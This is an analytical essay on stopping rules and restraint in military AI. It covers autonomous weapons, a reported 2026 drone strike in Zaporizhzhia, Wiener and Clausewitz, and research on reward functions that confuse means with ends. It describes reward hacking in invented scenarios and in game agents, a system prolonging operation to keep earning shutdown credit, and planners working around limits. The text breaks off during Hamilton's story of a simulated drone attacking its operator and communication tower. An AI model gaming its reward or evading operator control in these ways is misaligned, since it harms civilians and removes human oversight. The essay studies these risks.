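# Stopping rules and restraint in military AI systems with purely instrumental objectives

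## Autonomous weapons, their objectives and the question of restraint

Autonomous weapons are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, such as landmines and the automatic guns that defend warships against incoming missiles. Newer ones carry cameras and small computers with software trained on examples to recognise targets. Armed forces have also begun to test and field AI systems, including language models, that help staff decide what to attack and how.

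People who use such a system want the radar destroyed only so that their aircraft can get through, which helps them win a campaign and achieve some political result. The weapon works only towards destroying the radar. This leaves open when it will stop and how much it will hold back before then.

### Weapons, objectives and planners

The definition above is close to the one that most states and organisations use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes how these weapons work in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or weight, and it applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The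 user therefore chooses a class of targets, a place and a period, but not the specific target or the exact moment it is hit.

The US Department of Defense has a similar definition, which explicitly includes weapons that an operator can watch and override. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat it as the standard view and point out that it covers a wide range of weapons, from landmines to anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. Some governments have preferred a narrower definition. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood object that a definition built to reach that result has little other use. The broad definition is more practical for questions about restraint because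 it covers both the mine and the AI-guided drone, so one can ask what has changed between them.

A system's objective is what its choices are designed or trained to bring about. It can be a rule (detonate above a certain weight), a score (so many points per launcher destroyed) or an instruction in words. The term does not imply that the machine wants or understands anything. The objective is also distinct from what the system's users want. An army may lay a mine to close a road, but the mine's objective is an explosion under a heavy enough load.

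A planner is a system that compares courses of action by their expected results and picks or recommends the best one. A chess program is a planner, but a mine is not, because it has only one response. The distinction matters for restraint because a planner can find ways to serve its objective that nobody wrote down, and some of those may get around a limit its makers thought they had set.

### Three kinds of system

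In a fixed-rule weapon, the objective is built into the rule that triggers it. The designer sets that rule, and the commander decides where and when to activate the weapon. Examples include mines, close-in weapon systems (the ship's gun mentioned above), active protection systems, which shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle, and the Israeli Harpy, which circles an area and dives at radars. The Harpy dates from the late 1980s. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an early autonomous weapon with simple tracking functions and predictable behaviour.

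Any restraint such a weapon shows comes largely from those two people. The ICRC reports that armed forces use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or kept out, that many are fixed in place, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. The operator of a close-in gun can cancel or suspend an attack, but a mine has no operator, and its rule stays in force until something sets it off, someone clears it or the mechanism fails.

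In weapons with learned target recognition, developers train a neural network on images of, say, armoured vehicles until it recognises new examples. The rest of the mission stays rigid, with the weapon flying to a given area, finding one of these vehicles and hitting it. The objective is therefore split between the mission, which the operator loads, and the target profile, which the developers set through their choice of training images. The profile is stored in the network's numerical parameters, where nobody can read it as a rule.

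Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They add that such failures are hard to detect because the models are partly opaque. But a weapon like this makes no trade-offs between competing considerations. If it kills the wrong people, the likely causes are an error in matching targets or a bad mission, rather than an ingenious way of pursuing its objective.

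A planner's objective can come from the score developers used in training, from standing instructions written by the developers or the armed force, or from an officer's request. Often it comes from all three, and they may not agree. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list several command-and-control systems, with their status according to public data from 2019 to 2024. Defense Llama, a language model from the American company Scale AI for command, targeting and the synthesis of reports, was at the demonstration stage, as was ChatBIT, from the Chinese military. The US Project Maven was in use. How far any of these systems is a planner depends on its task. A language model does not compare courses of action when it condenses reports, but it does when an officer asks it for the best way to close a road by Thursday.

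An adviser of this sort is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person makes the decision, and the ICRC, in its questions and answers on military AI, classes "decision-support systems" separately. This distinction protects less than one might hope because, as the ICRC itself warns, users may over-trust a machine's output (automation bias) or rubber-stamp its recommendations under time pressure. When that happens, the objective behind the recommendation effectively determines the strike. A language model can also run as an agent, issuing commands to other software instead of only producing text for a person to read. If those commands release weapons without further approval, the system is both a planner and an autonomous weapon.

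Real systems don't fit neatly into these categories. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to attack Russian military* relays a Wall Street Journal account of three Ukrainian drones that decided among themselves when to strike a position. If that account is accurate, the drones did a small amount of planning within a mission set by people. Some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) can switch between waiting for human authorisation and attacking without it. What a system did on a given day is usually more informative than its maker's label for it.

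### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

If the investigators are right, a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 used learned recognition. Molniya drones attacked a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the fullest investigation, by The New York Times. On this account, an operator programmed a drone to fly to the petrol station, and on the approach it picked its final target on its own, using prior training to recognise objects such as propane tanks. It missed the tanks and, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, exploded close by after failing to get around a building near the station.

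Much of this is inferred from wreckage, and some of the inferences are stronger than others. The drones had cameras but no antennas for a link to an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting radio signals. This is good evidence that no pilot was controlling them by radio, but it doesn't show that they selected their own targets, because a drone flying to stored coordinates doesn't need a link to an operator either.

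The evidence for autonomous target selection is the drone's computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin that costs a few hundred dollars, and mainly the data stored on it. Ukrainian experts say that the module was unencrypted and held terrain images for navigation, along with code showing which categories of object the system had learned to recognise and attack. The Insider reports that Nvidia confirmed the hardware from photographs, but the interpretation of the code comes from the Ukrainian side. Reporters saw and photographed wreckage from two other drones, and Meduza notes that the remains of the one that killed the three people do not appear in the newspaper's article. Outlook India reports that Russia has not publicly confirmed any autonomous targeting.

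Some corroboration predates the strike. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had described another Molniya with only a camera and a computer on board. He took it as a sign that navigation, target identification and attack would all become autonomous. His account makes a one-off less likely, but it relies on the same kind of inference from the same kind of evidence.

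The strike may be the first of its kind by Russia, but it is not clearly the first overall. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believe these to be the first deaths Russia has inflicted with no human "in the loop". But Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's statement that autonomous drones killed two Russian soldiers in a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. The operators had sent ten quadcopters towards the front line, instructed to destroy everything they encountered. As reported, that objective contains no stopping condition and no restraint. The number of drones and the place people sent them limited the harm.

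In Zaporizhzhia, according to the investigators, operators chose the place and developers chose the categories of object. Neither Meduza nor The Insider describes any check for people standing near the tanks. Because the antenna was missing, no operator could call the drone back by radio once it was in the air. Builders have an ordinary military reason to leave out the radio link, since jamming can cut it and a drone that doesn't depend on it flies on. But leaving it out also removes the operator's means of stopping the attack.

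### Wiener's two warnings

The mathematician Norbert Wiener first stated the general problem more than sixty years earlier, with planners in mind. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from programs that played checkers. These programs assigned numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit the games that had been won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener argued that by then the programmer no longer effectively understood how the machine reached many of its moves.

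Wiener expected people to use learning machines to control "push-button war". No one could train such a machine on real wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first, and because weapons would change faster than experience could build up. The machine would have to train on war games, as staff officers already did. If a game's rules for victory differ from what a country actually wants, Wiener wrote, the machine may well produce a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing every interest the country has, including its survival. This can happen without any malfunction, because the points are what was later called a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

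Wiener also warned that being able to turn a machine off gives people control only if they have the information to know when to do it. He compared people without that information to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but send back no sense of where their limbs are, so that they can't stand up. When a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. He concluded that if people cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

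Wiener offered an argument and some fables, and the only learning machines he could cite played board games. His argument also applies only to the extent that people can't intervene in time. It applies less to a ship's gun when an operator watches it and can suspend its fire, and less still to a planner when a staff has two days to study its recommendation. It applies fully to the Zaporizhzhia drone, as investigators describe it, even though the drone was not a planner and its computer was cheap.

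The checkers programs Wiener described in the article were clumsy at finishing a game. Most of them applied the same strategy at every stage, and a weighting that worked on a crowded board was a poor guide when few pieces were left. Wiener thought a separate evaluation for the endgame would fix this. He did not connect the problem to stopping, but a war planner with a single score could have it too. Its measure might work tolerably in the middle of the fighting and badly near the end.

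### What the law already asks

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, binds the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, whatever weapon they use. Three of its rules set the minimum restraint they must show.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers must distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective when it contributes effectively to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage.

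The rule of proportionality prohibits attackers from launching an attack they expect to cause incidental civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. They must make that judgement beforehand, based on what they can reasonably foresee, and no legal formula exists for it.

Under the rule of precautions, attackers must take all feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target and choosing means that do less harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive.

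States are still negotiating over whether autonomous weapons need specific rules, but in the ICRC's view the existing rules are already demanding. People cannot delegate the judgements those rules require to a machine. Since the user doesn't know which target the weapon will strike or when, a commander has to assess in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and time it is active. This is manageable for a gun that fires at missiles over open sea, but very hard for a drone that looks for propane tanks, because whether a tank is a lawful target depends on what it is being used for, which a camera that matches shapes can't detect. The ICRC takes a similar view of all objects that become military objectives through their use, because the cues that identify them depend too much on context for a generalised target profile.

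### Stopping and restraint

A stopping rule is a condition under which a system stops using force, such as the destruction of a target radar, the end of a two-hour window or a ceasefire. Restraint means using less force, or attacking fewer targets, than would best serve the objective. In an older text on autonomous weapons, the ICRC asked whether they would be capable of cancelling an attack that risked disproportionate effects on civilians. Cancelling an attack is usually a form of restraint, because the mission continues and the weapon only forgoes one opportunity to advance it.

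A system can have a good stopping rule without restraint, or restraint without a good stopping rule. A drone that reliably shuts down after thirty minutes may attack everything in sight until then. A system that strikes only verified radars, and never with people nearby, shows a lot of restraint but may still be striking radars a week after the governments have made peace. Stopping and restraint also depend on different information. To stop at the right point, the system or its operator needs information about the state of the mission, and sometimes of the war. To show restraint, the system must detect what surrounds the target, and something must make that count against attacking.

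The objective itself can also work against both kinds of limit. This is barely a problem for a mine, which cannot look for a way around anything, but it may be the main problem for a planner. A planner is built to find the course of action that best serves its objective, and a limit rules out some courses of action. The question is whether people can give a system an objective that is only a means to something else and still have it stop at the right point and hold back on the way, even when continuing without restraint would serve that objective better.

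## What it means for a military objective to be purely instrumental

A person or system pursues a terminal goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps bring about something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the difference with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An AI assistant that sees only her choice can't tell which, yet the right kind of help depends on her reason. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she eats them for her health.

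The difference between instrumental and terminal goals matters most when circumstances change. An instrumental goal, unlike a terminal one, is no longer worth pursuing once people have achieved its purpose or can no longer do so.

Nearly every military objective is instrumental for the people who set it. When a machine carries out the objective, "purely instrumental" becomes ambiguous, because the same goal can be a means for the commander and final for the machine. Calling a goal "final" for a machine means only that the machine's choices depend on that goal and on nothing beyond it. Likewise, a machine "holds" an end if its choices depend on whether that end comes about.

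### One order, three readings

Suppose a commander orders a system to keep a bridge closed until everyone has left a nearby town, so that enemy troops on the far bank can't cross and catch the evacuation convoys on the road. The system controls several armed drones and can fire on vehicles that try to cross. The staff expect the evacuation to last until six in the evening, but it finishes at two.

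On what might be called the delegated reading, the closure is a means for the commander but a final goal for the system. The staff either give the system a score for every hour in which nothing crosses the bridge or give it a rule to fire at any vehicle on it. The evacuation is the commander's reason for the closure and may appear in the written order, but the system's choices don't depend on it. Nothing changes for the system at two o'clock, so it will fire on a vehicle at three just as it would have at one.

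The staff can add a condition that the system must stop when the town is empty. The system then needs a signal for "empty", such as a message from headquarters or a count of departing buses, and it will act on that signal even when the signal is wrong. The closure could continue after the town is empty because the radio on the last bus failed, or end with people still on the road because a clerk sent the message too early. Mines fit the delegated reading, and so does the drone in Zaporizhzhia as investigators describe it.

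On the end-aware reading, the system represents the evacuation and treats the closure as a means to it. When the town is empty, the closure no longer helps and the system stops. It would also stop if the enemy took the town at noon and made the evacuation impossible. The British defence ministry's narrow definition of "autonomous" required something like this.

But a system that can abandon the closure once it is useless can also abandon it for other reasons. If it calculates that hitting a crossroads ten kilometres away would protect the convoys better, it has reason to leave the bridge. The commander may also have had a second, unstated purpose, such as keeping the enemy on the far bank until a counter-attack the next morning. In that case the system opens the bridge at two and spoils the counter-attack.

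On the win-only reading, the system's final objective is to win the battle, and restraint matters only so far as it helps. The system stops firing and reopens the bridge at two if its own side needs the road, but it keeps firing if an enemy column is still waiting to cross. It may still show considerable restraint. For example, it might spare the bridge itself because friendly tanks will need it next week, and leave an ambulance alone because footage of the wreck would lose the government an ally. While someone is filming, an observer might not be able to distinguish it from a system with a firm rule against attacking ambulances.

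A human sentry with the same order wouldn't fit any of these readings very well. The sentry has probably heard what the closure is for, and has ends unrelated to the order, like getting home alive or not killing a family in a car. "Purely" rules out such ends, and much of the difficulty about restraint comes from their absence.

### Clausewitz and Arendt on force as a means

The idea that military force is a means is much older than autonomous weapons. Early in the nineteenth century, the Prussian general Clausewitz, in *On War*, defined war as an act of violence intended to make an opponent do one's will. Violence is the means and the opponent's submission is the object. Clausewitz argued that one must disarm the enemy to be sure of submission, so disarmament becomes the immediate aim. In theory, it "takes the place of the final object", which is then left out of the calculation.

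Clausewitz finds nothing in war, considered apart from its political purpose, that would limit violence. He describes three interactions that push it towards an extreme. A side that uses force without reserve gains an advantage over one that doesn't, so each must match the other. Neither is safe until it has disarmed its opponent. Each must also exceed the other's resources and will, which leads the other to increase its own. He concludes that introducing "a principle of moderation" into the theory of war itself would be absurd. If civilised nations fight less cruelly, he thinks the cause is their social conditions and their relations with one another, which limit war from outside.

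That is only the abstract half of Clausewitz's argument. Real wars would go to the extreme, he says, only if they were isolated acts, came down to a single decision, and were unaffected by the political situation people expect afterwards. None of these conditions holds, so the political object returns as the standard for both the military aim and the amount of effort, and people give up a small object more easily. For Clausewitz, then, restraint comes from people who keep the political object in view and adjust their effort to it. A machine on the delegated reading can't make that adjustment, because its objective has permanently replaced the purpose. Its limited means may still keep it from going to an extreme, since a drone with two grenades can do only so much damage whatever its objective.

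Two further remarks in the same chapter fit the other readings well. Clausewitz accepts that the political object is sometimes unsuitable as a military aim, so commanders must choose an equivalent, which may have to be much greater than the object itself. Such an equivalent is a proxy goal, and armies used these long before anyone could program one. He also argues that, in the abstract, once both sides have armed, the only motive either has to pause is to wait for a more favourable moment. This is restraint on the win-only reading, and it ends when that moment arrives.

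In *Reflections on Violence*, the political theorist Arendt (1969) treats the instrumental character of force as a reason to be suspicious of it. "Violence is by nature instrumental", she writes, and like all means it needs guidance and justification from the end it pursues. The justification becomes less plausible the further off the end is. It is clearest in self-defence, where the danger is present and the end is immediate. She thinks violence can remain rational only when it pursues short-term goals, because nobody can reliably foresee the consequences of acting. Closing a bridge for an afternoon would pass this test fairly easily, but a standing instruction to wear down the enemy's supply system over several years would not.

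Arendt warns that the means are always in danger of overwhelming the end, even when goals are short-term. Her reasons are political, namely that action is irreversible and that the most likely result of violence is a more violent world. *From Violence to Terror*, an article on her thought, describes the extreme case, in which violence left to its own logic loses the distinction between means and aims and becomes its own purpose. Her argument concerns human politics and does not predict a machine that maximises a score, but it gives a reason to expect trouble even when the objective is sound and everyone involved is human.

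Arendt also identifies a check on violence that doesn't come from the objective. She argues that a government's superiority in weapons lasts only as long as soldiers obey, and that their obedience rests on opinion, which can change within hours. She thought only robot soldiers could remove this dependence, perhaps letting one man with a button destroy whomever he pleased. Her subject was revolution and domestic rule, but the point also applies at the bridge. A gun crew that hears at two o'clock that the town is empty may well question the next order to fire, even if nobody has written a stopping rule. An army that replaces the crew with machines loses this check.

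### When a reward function mixes means with ends

In work partly funded by the US Army Research Office, Marklund and colleagues show mathematically, for one small case, how much a means must displace an end before it does harm. They study reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm finds a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. The reward function, *r*, assigns a number to each state the system can be in. The value function, *V*, also counts the rewards likely to follow from that state. A pure means is a state with little or no reward but a high value.

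A designer or a learning procedure may end up with a proxy reward function that conflates the two. Marklund and colleagues define this as a proxy *p* that, apart from a change of scale and a constant, equals

*p* = (1 − β) *r* + β *V*

where β, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1. At 0.01 the proxy is almost entirely true reward with a trace of value mixed in. At 1 it treats value as if it were reward.

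Their example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability, ε. A successful attempt takes the system to the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 and the system can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward, *M*, and sends it straight back to the common state. The best policy is always to keep moving.

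Suppose that *M* is 100 and ε is 1 in 100, so the wait in the common state averages 100 steps. A full round takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or slightly under 1 per step. Now suppose the proxy gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5 instead of −1 and is otherwise correct. Under the proxy, staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step, while going round earns only about 1, so the algorithm stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 at every step, the worst result any policy in this example can produce.

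The general theorem is that this happens for any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, provided that *M* is large enough and ε is small enough. In this environment, a small error in the reward can cause a large loss, and a reward for useful intermediate steps can fail to lead the system along the route a person would take.

Conflation can also arise without anyone making an obvious mistake. In a common training method, people compare two short clips of behaviour and say which they prefer, and the algorithm treats their choice as a judgement only of what happens within each clip. But people also consider what is likely to happen after a clip ends. An officer comparing simulated drone missions would probably prefer the clip that ends with the enemy column halted at the bridge, even though no one in it has yet reached safety.

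Marklund and colleagues model such raters as adding the value of the final state to their judgement. If the raters make unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same starting state, and these comparisons together link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation. In the three-state example, when the wait is long, this leads to the worst policy even if *M* is only slightly above 1.

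The result requires an environment with some high-reward states that the system can't visit often, and some high-value but low-reward states that it can. An evacuation seems to have both. A town can be evacuated only once, but drones can keep the bridge closed hour after hour while they have fuel, which harms anyone who needs to cross. If the system earns many points for hours of closure as well as for people brought to safety, and it also schedules the convoys, it may raise its score by slowing them down. This is an extrapolation from a three-state model, and no one has reported it in a military system.

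Marklund and colleagues' theorem on slight conflation covers only the example. They expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for most real settings, and they leave a general theorem to later work. Their closest empirical case comes from an earlier experiment with Atari games, in which an agent trained on a learned reward function had to use a ladder to reach a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there. This matches the theory, although the game had no real-world consequences.

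A deadline solves only part of the problem. If the system in the example starts from the instrumental goal and has a fixed number of steps, the policy with the highest proxy score is to stay there until just before time runs out and then collect *M*. The system achieves the end, but as late as possible and with losses from the delay throughout. Not every reward for progress is dangerous, however. Marklund and colleagues point to a method from 1999 that adds such rewards without changing which policies are best. Roughly, it subtracts for each step away from the goal what it added for the step towards it, so circling earns nothing. The risk comes from repeatedly rewarding the means for its own sake.

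The same problem can arise when the goal is shutdown. Suppose people ultimately want a system to shut down, and the proxy gives it some credit for steps towards shutting down. Marklund and colleagues point out that the system may then have an incentive to stay on to keep collecting the credit. Rewarding a weapon for winding down an operation could therefore prolong the operation.

### The sceptical argument

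Restraint is stable if it holds even when breaking it would serve the objective. The ideas above can be put together into an argument that a system with nothing but instrumental objectives can't have stable restraint:

1. The objective is a means to an end that the system does not hold.
2. A system like that has no reason of its own to stop when the end is met, lost or no longer worth the cost.
3. Any rule that people add is either another proxy goal or a price, meaning a cost inside the objective that a large enough gain outweighs.
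4. A capable planner works around a rule that lowers its score.

A "reason of its own" is something in the objective that makes stopping better than continuing. If all four premises are true, such a system will show restraint only until restraint hinders its objective enough. The argument is reconstructed from writers with different concerns, and none of those discussed here asserts all four premises.

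Clausewitz and Arendt both hold that force is a means to something else, which is the part of premise 1 that concerns people. The part about machines is closer to Wiener's warning about the purpose people put into a machine. Marklund and colleagues show one way training can make a system pursue a means as its end. Whether a given weapon satisfies premise 1 depends on how people built it.

Arendt's claim that violence always needs guidance from its end supports Premise 2, and the philosophy of practical reason supports it more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes the common view that reasons "transmit" from ends to means, so that there is reason to take the means because there is reason to achieve the end. If so, a system without the end has no access to the reason for the means and cannot detect when that reason no longer holds.

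Premise 3 is the most ambitious of the four. Marklund and colleagues suggest something close to it when they imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists get such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI with a flawed learned reward might induce one-minute abstentions indefinitely, because a cured patient brings in no further reward. The provider would notice and patch this behaviour, but the system might then pursue another instrumental goal that needs another patch.

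"Might" is much weaker than "any". The therapist case also leaves out fixed limits, such as a list of forbidden targets, which sit outside the score and which no gain can override. These limits can still restrain a machine that would gain by ignoring them, even though it has to recognise a forbidden target by some measurable sign, like a red cross on a roof, and that sign is itself an imperfect proxy.

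Premise 4 goes back to Wiener's war-gaming machine. It is related to an argument several writers make in the theory of shutdown, that staying switched on helps a system achieve almost any goal. The premise is only about planners.

### Do means carry limits of their own?

The first two premises look less secure once we consider what it is to hold something as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Kenny, who has reason to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. Baking one giant loaf would leave no flour for the cake. So he presumably has no reason to bake the giant loaf, even though doing so is a means to baking a loaf, which he does have reason to do.

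Blowing up a bridge is a very reliable way to keep it closed, but it would also ruin next week's advance if the troops need to cross there. A system that treats the closure as one part of a larger plan will count this against using explosives, without needing a separate rule about bridges.

In a case from the same article that bears on stopping, a doctor is certain to give a patient a drug that will relieve the pain. A second drug would first neutralise that one and then combine with it into a third drug, which would also relieve the pain. The doctor seems to have no reason to give the second drug, however small its drawbacks, because the patient will get relief without it. Closing the bridge after two o'clock is superfluous in a similar way. Even if closing it had no drawbacks, the evacuation would give no reason to do it.

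Some alignment researchers find hope in this kind of observation. They argue that an instrumental goal has implicit limits that a terminal goal lacks, because someone who pursues it as part of a larger plan has to avoid damaging the rest of the plan. These limits become broader when the future is uncertain. A unit that doesn't know what the brigade will need tomorrow has reason to save ammunition and leave roads usable. When several units share a plan, each also has reason to act predictably and report what it is doing, so that the others can work around it. This behavior resembles what researchers call corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or turn it off.

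The same researchers go further and suggest dropping the terminal goal altogether. Many different goals need the same few things, such as space, energy, money and information, so a system that avoided interfering with these would stay out of nearly everyone's way. It would treat all its goals as means. If this worked, the system's restraint would come from having purely instrumental objectives, which is nearly the opposite of what the sceptical argument claims.

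The obvious reply is that the limits protect only what serves the same end. A unit spares its neighbour's ammunition because both are fighting the same campaign. The farmer who lives on the far bank contributes nothing to that campaign, so the plan gives no reason to protect him. On this view, the units cooperate because they share an end, not because their goals are instrumental, and two systems that shared a terminal goal would cooperate as well. Even between friendly units, the protection is conditional. A commander who leaves a rearguard behind so that the rest of the force can escape sacrifices that unit's task to the plan, and may be right to do so.

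Defenders of the idea hope that much the same constraints will arise under many different ends, so that a system that respects them will also get along with strangers. This seems plausible to me in a warehouse or a hospital, but war is a particularly bad setting for it. Almost any goal requires roads, fuel, electricity and communications, and armies attack these same things to stop the enemy from achieving its goals. A system that respected everyone's access to them couldn't close the bridge. To be useful, it would need to know whose plans to protect and whose to obstruct, and that information has to come from a government or from the law.

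Critics also raise a practical objection to removing a system's final goal. A system with a final goal can check a proposed action by asking whether it would make that goal harder to achieve. Without one, it has to rely on general constraints like "keep actions reversible". Critics expect these constraints to be either so loose that a clever planner could get around them or so tight that the system can't act. One of their suggestions is to give the system a rough sense of what is normal and have it stop and ask a person when an action falls outside it. That would work for a planner advising a headquarters, but not for a drone without a radio, which has no way to ask.

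How much of the first two premises holds depends on which reading of "purely instrumental" is used. On the delegated reading, premise 1 is true by construction, because the people who set up the system left out the end that its objective serves. Premise 2 then largely follows. Some objectives can be completed, and a weapon sent to destroy one radar has nothing left to do once the radar is destroyed. But it stops because it has completed the objective, and if it had not found the radar, it would keep searching after the war was over. The implicit limits don't apply here, because the system has no larger plan that its actions could damage.

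On the end-aware reading, premise 1 is false of the closure, and premise 2 fails in two of its three parts. The system stops when the evacuation is complete or has become impossible. It still has no reason to stop when the evacuation is no longer worthwhile, because it has nothing to weigh the evacuation against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a college where reforms need unanimous approval and one old don resists every change, so that killing him is a necessary means to improving policy. This is obviously a decisive objection to the plan, but it comes from the value of the don's life and could not be found by thinking only about college policy.

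The evacuation is also a means, so premise 1 applies again one level up. A designer could add the end that the evacuation serves, and the end above that one. Arendt thought the chain stops at peace, because the question of what peace is for has no answer. However, nobody knows how to write "peace on terms we can accept" as a score. Clausewitz observed that the same political object can affect the same people differently at different times, which suggests that a description of the government's end that is correct in March might be wrong by June. An end-aware system would need someone to keep updating it, and it would need to accept the updates.

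The hopeful argument is strongest when the system aims only to win, but this is also where it fails most clearly. Winning a battle takes many resources over a long time, so such a system would protect bridges, stocks and the goodwill of allies without a special rule. It would leave the ambulance alone as long as cameras were there, because an attack could lose that goodwill. But the government wants to win for a political purpose that the system doesn't share, so the system would have no reason to stop if the government decided that the war was no longer worth fighting.

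None of the three readings protects the farmer if he tries to drive across at noon, while the closure still serves the evacuation. Letting him through would slightly endanger the convoys and would not help the campaign. The system will hold its fire only if it gives his life some weight in its choices, or if a rule that doesn't depend on the objective forbids the shot.

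## How a proxy goal goes wrong in a military task

A sensor can count gunshots or burning vehicles, but it can't measure whether a road is safe or an enemy is close to giving up, so developers give a system a measurable proxy goal instead. The third premise of the sceptical argument is that any rule people add to such a system is another proxy goal or a penalty, so it matters how proxy goals fail. A proxy goal can fail because it leaves out something people wanted, because the system raises its score without producing the result, or because the system has learned to pursue something other than the score.

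### What the objective leaves out

A badly specified objective causes harm even when the system does exactly what its developers wrote. The developers want a result that meets many conditions, most of them too obvious to mention, but they write down only the part they can measure. On a test range with no bystanders, the unwritten conditions hold anyway. When the system is later used somewhere they don't hold, its objective does not account for the difference.

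Colijn and Podar (2025) illustrate this and other failures with short scenarios, all invented, in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In one, a drone with orders to neutralise targets in a city finds one in a crowded marketplace and attacks without taking the civilians into account. In another, a weapon that adapts during a conflict learns to prioritise the enemy's supply system and then attacks civilian bridges and power stations.

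In the power-station case, destroying the station may well weaken the enemy, which is the weapon's purpose, but the objective doesn't include the hospital on the same grid. Colijn and Podar class this as specification gaming, in which a system exploits a loophole in its rules, though the system doesn't need a loophole to attack the station.

Developers can repair an omission once they know about it, for example by adding a penalty for damage to civilian objects. Harm to the marketplace is easy to foresee, but harm to a water-pumping station that draws its power from a military generator is harder to foresee. A weapon that adapts to the enemy will keep encountering cases that nobody listed.

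### A high score without the result

Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. It is closely related to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Colijn and Podar describe a system that has to reduce the enemy's presence in an area by minimising the sound of gunfire. The measure is reasonable at first, because more enemy soldiers usually means more shooting. But the system can also lower the reading by removing other sources of noise, so it starts attacking construction work and fireworks, since building sites are easier to find than snipers. The readings fall even though enemy soldiers who hold their fire are unharmed.

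The scenario combines two failures, a recognition error and reward hacking. Colijn and Podar write that the system interprets the noises as potential threats, which would be a recognition error that a better sensor might fix. A better sensor would make no difference to a system that was purely hacking its reward, because it would attack even correctly identified fireworks for raising the noise level. An observer on the ground would see the same attacks in both cases.

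Real examples of reward hacking come mostly from games and simulations. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several. An agent playing a boat-racing game drove in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. In a simulation that rewarded creatures for speed, they evolved long legs and fell over, because falling counted as fast movement. Simulated swimmers got free energy from errors in the physics software.

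*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with agents that are part of the world they act on, distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law. All four could affect the gunfire measure:

- Regressional: headquarters adopts the patrol plan that had the quietest month, and part of that quiet was luck.
- Causal: the system makes the area quieter by a means that has no effect on the enemy, such as closing the building site.
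- Extremal: the area falls completely silent because everyone has fled, a condition in which noise no longer tracks enemy strength at all.
- Adversarial: the enemy learns what the system reacts to and plays recorded gunfire next to a hospital.

According to *Embedded Agency*, these forms tend to appear in roughly this order as a system optimises harder. The adversarial form is the hardest to detect in advance, partly because an adversary would rather wait until testing is over to start manipulating the measure. Weapons developers have to assume that someone will try this, while most commercial software developers can hope that nobody is trying very hard.

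### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story about reward hacking at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* reproduces his account. He said that the Air Force had trained a drone in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. In his account, the drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator made the final decision. Sometimes the operator said no, and the drone lost points. "So what did it do?" Hamilton said. "It killed the operator." The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

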